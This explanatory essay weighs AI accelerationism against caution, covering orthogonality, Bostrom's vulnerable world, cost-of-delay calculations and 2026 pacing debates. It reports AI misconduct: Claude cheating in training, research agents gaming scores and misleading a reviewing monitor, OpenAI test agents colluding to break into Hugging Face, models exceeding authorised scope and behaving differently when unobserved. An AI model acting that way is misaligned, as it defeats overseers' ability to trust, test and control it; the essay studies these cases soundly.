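He gives an example from Anthropic's research. The company told Claude not to cheat in training exercises where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. Few people would have predicted this problem, but the solution was simple. Anthropic told Claude to cheat whenever it could, since this would help the company find flaws in the exercises.

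### Land's denial

Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. Pollack explains in *Of Machines and Monkeys* that Land starts from the idea that any intelligence will have certain basic drives, which are much the same as Bostrom's intermediate goals. Land argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a useful one, so no goal is independent of survival and growth. This may be a fair account of where goals come from, but a goal can persist after it stops serving its original function. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and people still act on it while using contraception.

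Land also appeals to the Will-to-Think, the drive to reflect on and improve oneself, including one's values. He thinks a system that refuses to examine its values has chosen to be stupid, and will probably lose to one that does. A former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, concludes in the LessWrong post *book review xenosystems* that this argument defeats looser versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve existing human values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not assume this.

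An agent can also examine its goal without giving it up. The machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could think about that goal for years, realise that it would calculate fewer digits with any other, and keep it. Bostrom does describe cases in which an agent would have reason to change its goals. For example, it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. This offers accelerationists some hope that competition could reward trustworthy AI. However, the AI would need to be trustworthy only to those whose cooperation it needed, who might eventually be other AI systems rather than people.

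If Land were right, accelerationists who promise benefits to people would have a weaker case. A superintelligence whose only goal was its own growth would have no more reason to look after people than one whose only goal was calculating digits of pi.

### Discoveries that help attackers

Even an AI system that does exactly what its users ask can cause harm if they intend harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). He thinks luck, rather than care, explains why nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

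Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Physicists didn't know this in 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If anyone could have made a bomb from cheap household materials, governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from every home.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual who wants to commit a terrible crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that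 lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Suppose one major discovery in a thousand is a black ball. A civilisation that makes ten major discoveries a year has about a 10 per cent chance of drawing a black ball within a decade. If AI raises the rate to 100 a year, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. But the slower civilisation would reach the same 63 per cent after a century, so slowing down only postpones the danger unless people use the time to lower the total risk, by preparing or by avoiding the worst inventions.

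Amodei argues that AI could make such inventions more dangerous. Causing mass death takes both ability and motive, and he thinks the two seldom occur together. Someone with the skill to create a biological weapon has probably spent years in education and has a promising career to lose. Exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs by post for nearly 20 years, are rare. A very capable AI system could give an angry person bioweapon skills that they would never have acquired alone.

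Suppose one person in a million would kill enormous numbers of people if they could. That is about 8,000 people worldwide, and Bostrom thinks the true share may well be higher. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, fewer than one person on average has both. If AI gave everyone the skill, all 8,000 would have both.

But besides skill, an attacker needs materials, equipment and time for experiments that may fail, so the bottlenecks that slow medical research would slow attackers too. AI companies can also train their models to refuse to help. These obstacles make the 8,000 in this example an upper limit rather than a forecast.

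Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would cut this kind of risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would take one person or thousands to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

### Can wide access balance power?

Zuckerberg's answer is to give everyone superintelligence, so that no one can dominate the rest. This is most convincing where defenders can share what they learn. Once a company fixes a flaw in a program, it can send the same fix to every user. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders have to find and fix nearly all of them. If a program has 10,000 flaws and engineers fix 99 per cent of them, 100 are left. Biological threats are harder still to defend against, because no one can protect every human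 body as quickly as a company can update software.

A balance of power also requires AI systems not to fail together. Amodei points out that companies use similar training methods, and that most systems may come from a handful of underlying models. If ten systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of turning on people, the chance that all ten will do so is one in ten billion. If the danger comes from a flaw in a shared training method, that chance could be close to one in ten. Wide access would therefore protect people better if the systems differed from one another.

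Accelerationists can also object that the alternative is dangerous. Bostrom says that general protection against black balls would require very effective policing and global governance, and in some cases real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. A government with that power could itself cause a catastrophe. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that critics often misread him on this point. Bostrom treats surveillance as necessary if a sufficiently deadly biological black ball appears, and says the case for it is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also accepts that surveillance has serious disadvantages, so his argument is a reason to look for protection that doesn't require it.

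### The order of inventions

One way to guard against dangerous inventions is to influence which inventions come first. Bostrom favours differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing the order can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible. If a new disease and its vaccine are both bound to appear, millions of lives may depend on which appears first.

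In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turns this idea into a rival form of accelerationism. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend against diseases, weapons, hackers and false information, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks e/acc pays too little attention to defence. When attack is easier than defence, he argues, spreading power widely leaves everyone in constant danger, or tempted to accept a protector who stays in charge permanently.

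Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months because buildings already filter their air and 60 per cent of people follow simple advice from pocket virus detectors. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters that halve transmission would reduce this to 1.5, and perfectly effective precautions by 60 per cent of people would reduce it to 1.2, so the disease would still spread with either measure alone. Both together would reduce it to 0.6, and the outbreak would die out without anyone having to identify an attacker or track people's movements.

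These defences take time to build. The objection Buterin found most persuasive was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, long before the air filters were installed. In response, he also proposed legal liability for harm caused by AI and a way to restrict the world's AI computing power for a year or two in an emergency. He regards both measures as temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

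Accelerationists can reply that nobody knows enough to choose which technologies should come first. Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction led to power stations as well as bombs. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball's colour represents how beneficial or harmful the technology is. He admits that this metaphor must be modified to make sense of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, because people need some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it. Sometimes people can predict whether a technology will mostly help or harm. Better detection of disease outbreaks is mostly protective, while a cheaper way to enrich uranium would make electricity slightly cheaper and bombs much easier to build.

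General-purpose AI is harder to classify because it speeds up both attack and defence. But companies can choose who uses a new model first and for what. Zuckerberg's proposal to let government engineers secure critical systems before a model's release is a form of differential development, although he presents it as part of an argument for speed.

### Can markets correct the errors?

Verdon and Bayeslord argue that competition corrects mistakes better than central control does. Buterin gives them some support. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety tests on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model about as good as the best for a reported $6 million, so the threshold already looked out of date. Buterin also criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through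 the air. Under central control, a mistake that might have affected only one company's customers can affect everyone at once.

Markets work best when people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Bostrom imagines a technology that saves each user a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world's people use it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to persuade that many people to use it. Someone who earns $30,000 a year would save less than $300, and her own decision would make no noticeable difference to the outcome. Competition makes this worse, because a company that refuses to use the technology will have higher costs than its rivals.

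Liability could make companies pay for such harm without a regulator having to predict it. Buterin suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over, which would encourage them to secure it. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $1 trillion, but the average cost to the company is only $10 billion. Armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, may not have to pay at all.

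### AI that does safety research

More intelligence also means more research into safety, and accelerationists now have some evidence for this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, helping with harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain the model, tested them and shared their results. The agents could not copy answers from a more capable model.

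Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, though its ordinary average would be 40 per cent. The agents had to improve on every test without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

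For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, in comparison runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

The agents also outperformed human specialists. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflected luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

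In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This gives hope that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of test to choose its methods, which would tend to raise the score, and the test covered only the ten known problems.

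Safety research may be harder to automate for the problems that matter most. Agents can't improve a score for a problem that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. Some problems may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer than the 30 minutes of training in this study. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability.

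The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but in some it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating affected the main results, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. More capable agents might hide it better. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, which makes Claude, so independent teams should repeat the study.

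The study supports the claim that AI can do useful safety research. It doesn't support building more capable AI faster, because the agents succeeded with a model that already existed. A company could use instances of that model for safety research without speeding up anything else, as proponents of differential development recommend.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

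The breach shows that AI systems can become very good at a task without reliably staying within the limits people set. It also weakens the hope that many AI systems will check one another, because the attack went ahead even though about 500 agents did not take part.

The attack is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, which is very different from trying to take over the world. People also discovered the attack and contained it. Estimating the chance of something far worse would require knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble and whether such behaviour becomes more or less common as models improve, and one famous failure can't establish either.

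In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Newer models can evidently still exceed their authorised scope. But the decision gives accelerationists some support, because a company under intense competition withheld a product from customers.

That kind of correction depends on tests that reveal the problem. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model to believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse. A good result in a safety test may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test, though a bad result is still a useful warning.

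## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Testing an AI system properly takes time, and people continue to die of disease in the meantime. Marc Andreessen uses this as a moral argument for speed. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his belief that AI can save lives "if we let it". Fortune (2023) quotes his stronger claim that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI could have prevented them but was stopped from existing.

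He is right that delay can have victims, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a cure had arrived a year earlier. But murder requires an intention to kill, and someone who delays AI to make it safer intends to prevent deaths. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide until its maker supplied more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. If it had turned out to be safe, her caution would have delayed a useful drug, but that still wouldn't have been comparable to murder.

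If holding back an AI system that would have saved lives is murder, as Andreessen claims, then releasing a rushed system that kills people is at least as bad. His claim supports moving as fast as possible only if the benefits are nearly certain and the risks negligible.

### What a year's delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI would prevent half of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by:

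30 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.37 per cent

A delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. If it cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, it would save 82 million lives on average and lose 30 million. A cut from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent would save only 8.2 million, fewer than the delay would lose. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

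| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 |
| AI prevents a tenth of all deaths | 0.07 |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.73 |
| Half of all deaths, counted in years of life | 0.09 |
| Half of all deaths, with 100 billion future people included | 0.03 |

The assumption that AI would immediately prevent half of all deaths is generous. If clinical trials and hospitals limit how quickly new treatments reach patients, AI that arrives a year earlier might deliver cures only a few months earlier.

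The row for years of life is based on the assumption that each person saved gains 10 years, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction. Delay looks less harmful on this measure because most people who die are old. But if AI could make old people young again, they would gain as many years as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.37.

The calculation also assumes that delay lowers the risk. If companies waste the year, 30 million people die without any reduction in risk, and if a more reckless company takes the lead, the risk may rise. Someone who thinks the total risk of extinction from AI is below 0.37 per cent can't justify a year's delay by counting only people now alive, even if the delay would eliminate that risk.

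### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom supplied many of the arguments for caution about AI, but his recent work gives accelerationists some support. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

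He counts only people who already exist, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If AI could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence now, rather than never, therefore raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

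Average life expectancy can rise even if almost everyone dies. If AI killed 97 per cent of people and gave each survivor 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to 42, but few people would consider that a good outcome. A company that launches superintelligence also takes the risk on behalf of everyone, without the consent that a surgeon needs from a patient.

The choice between now and never also leaves out waiting. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk each year, the best delay depends on how high the risk starts and how quickly it falls. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

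| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% of its level a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research is very fast. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 19 per cent. After that, the average person loses more from the chance of dying during another year's wait than they gain in safety.

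That threshold depends on a questionable simplification. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Only about 0.76 per cent of the world's people die in a year, because most are still young. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold. If the death rate stayed at its actual level, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent would rise from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent. Today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so the best delay would be a little shorter, but still much longer than eight months.

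Other assumptions change the answer less. For the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the delay Bostrom calculates grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. It falls to zero if they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good.

People also have different interests in the timing of a launch. A 90-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy child has time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, because poor and sick people have less to lose. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy.

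### How much risk is wealth worth?

Accelerationists promise wealth as well as longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones stresses that he made up the risk. People should keep using AI as long as:

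yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. If using AI for a year carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the cost is therefore 6 per cent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 per cent gain. If the risk were 2 per cent, the cost would be 12 per cent and people should not use AI at all.

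As people grow richer they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop using AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

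In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest risk they should accept in return for each benefit.

| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk. If γ is 2 and a year of life today is worth 6 units of well-being, a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling, which halves the benefit of getting there at once.

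Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way, so halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk. Andreessen's argument is therefore stronger on medicine than on abundance. But the 29 per cent figure assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and that waiting would never make this benefit safer to obtain.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include this option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and corrected code released in August 2025 shows that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because extinction would also end every culture and leave nobody to rebuild.

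Economists usually estimate γ from ordinary choices, such as how much people save. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares values of γ from 0.7 to 2, warns that estimates made this way may not describe how much risk of extinction humanity would accept.

### Future generations

Counting people who don't yet exist can reverse the case for speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like the strongest possible argument for haste. Each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would lose 10^23 lives, or more than 10 trillion a second. This estimate assumes 10 billion people around each of the supercluster's 10 trillion stars.

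Extinction would lose the whole future, whereas delay loses only part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also noted in 2003 that people who care only about those already alive should give more weight to speed, so his 2026 paper doesn't contradict the earlier one.

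Barnett rejects this reasoning whether or not AI successors would matter morally, because he thinks nobody can foresee effects so far ahead. He says critics who use the long-term argument must show that delay would permanently improve the future rather than postpone the same outcome. This is a fair demand, and a delay would meet it if it actually prevented extinction, because extinction is permanent.

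Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, finds a similar gap in the accelerationists' own argument. Suppose scientists could bring all progress forward by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people get an extra year at the high standard of living they will have reached by then. If progress causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner. Forethought's edition of the paper gives the example of an invention that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery.

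Whether jumping ahead a year is beneficial depends on whether it also brings humanity's end a year closer. Suppose life this year is worth 100 units, and a year of life just before the end will be worth 1,000. If the date of the end is fixed, jumping ahead replaces a year worth 100 with one worth 1,000, a gain of 900. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity skips this year and gets nothing in return, a loss of 100. Ord thinks people know too little about which case is real, and suggests choosing which kinds of progress to advance instead of advancing all of them.

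Slowing or halting technological progress may also be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that if risky technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, faster progress can shorten the time people spend exposed to them. For example, a civilisation that faces a 0.5 per cent chance of destruction each year until it invents good defences has a total risk of about 22 per cent if the defences take 50 years, and about 12 per cent if they take 25. The paper adds that rich societies will spend more on safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall as they grow richer.

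Faster progress reduces total risk only if the danger builds up over time. If each invention carries its own risk, as in Bostrom's urn, the total is the same however quickly people make them. Very capable AI could be a danger of this kind, since much of the risk comes from launching it. It could also help defend against older dangers, so launching it could add one risk while reducing others.

A later version of the paper concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner thus give a good reason not to stop all progress, but their conclusion does not imply that the fastest possible growth is safest. According to a summary, Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* criticises Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model for linking risk to how much people consume, when the most worrying risks seem to come from technology.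 If so, getting richer need not reduce those risks.

### Would a delay make AI safer?

Barnett would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. The earlier illustration supports both judgements. Lowering the risk by ten points would save 820 million lives in expectation, far more than the 30 million lost to a year's delay. Lowering it by one point would save only 82 million, while a decade's delay would lose 300 million. His estimate that a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths is too high, because only about 620 million people would die of all causes in that time at the current rate.

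He sides with the accelerationists because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because many people used them and engineers fixed the problems that appeared. He thinks AI is following the same path, since language models have become better at doing what users want and following safety rules.

Barnett's examples are all technologies whose accidents left survivors to investigate. People can learn from a plane crash, or from an AI system that breaks into another company's computers, but not from an accident that kills everyone. Learning from use also takes time. If companies replace their models before anyone understands the problems with the old ones, his argument supports a steadier pace.

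One compromise would be to speed up medical AI while slowing other AI. Barnett thinks this would achieve little because medical progress depends on the whole economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which also needed an industry that could make large amounts of liquid helium. He argues that general-purpose AI is dangerous because it is so useful. If he is right, people can't get most of the benefits without the risks, which makes it more important to know how large the risks are.

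Speed can also be dangerous because it gives people less time to decide, and faster technology does not make politicians think faster or parliaments meet more often. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

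The value of a delay depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after engineers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice supports much of what accelerationists want during development, but it calls for a pause when they would be most eager to launch.

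Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. Work may move to secret or military projects, or to countries that care less about safety. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap ahead when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide could require an oppressive government. These risks are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, though several of them, such as secrecy and military control, could also arise in an unrestrained race.

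### The calls for pacing in 2026

The argument over speed became public among AI companies in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". AI employees issued their own call in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

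Amodei proposes slowing AI development rather than stopping it. He expects enormous benefits from AI, so he can accept the accelerationists' estimate of the benefits lost to delay and still think a slower approach worthwhile. But of his three proposals, inside evaluators are the easiest for companies to adopt alone, and they would slow development only if companies delayed a system when the evaluators found a problem.

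Others rejected an industry-wide slowdown. The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg suggested slowing the whole industry was unnecessary, though he also mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns. A company can therefore oppose a general slowdown and still delay a particular model, but this leaves the decision with the company, which bears only part of the harm if it is wrong.

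### The objection that rivals would not slow down

The most common practical objection to slowing down is that competitors would carry on. Suppose two companies are equally close to superintelligence. If both launch now, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and if both spend a year on safety, it falls to 5 per cent. If only one waits, the other launches first and the risk is still 10 per cent. The company that waited loses the market without making anyone safer, so each company has a reason to hurry regardless of what the other does.

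This explains why a company might not slow down by itself, but it doesn't make the race good for the world. Everyone, including both companies, would be better off if the risk were 5 per cent. In a population of 8.2 billion, the lower risk would save 410 million lives on average, against the 30 million lost to a year's delay in the illustration. The objection is therefore a reason to seek an agreement, and accelerationists who use it need to show that no workable agreement is possible.

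Wealth alone won't end the race either. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, points out that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest.

A company that is six months ahead of its competitors can spend five months on safety and still launch first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead. That lead is shorter than most of the delays in his tables, so a company acting alone could rarely wait as long as his model recommends.

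Longer delays would require governments to act. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, Bostrom suggests, both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Either country could still cheat, especially if smaller data centres became powerful enough to do the same work. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios and Reuters. Neither measure limits how fast anyone builds AI, but the channel could help the two sides check each other's claims if they later agreed to a pause.
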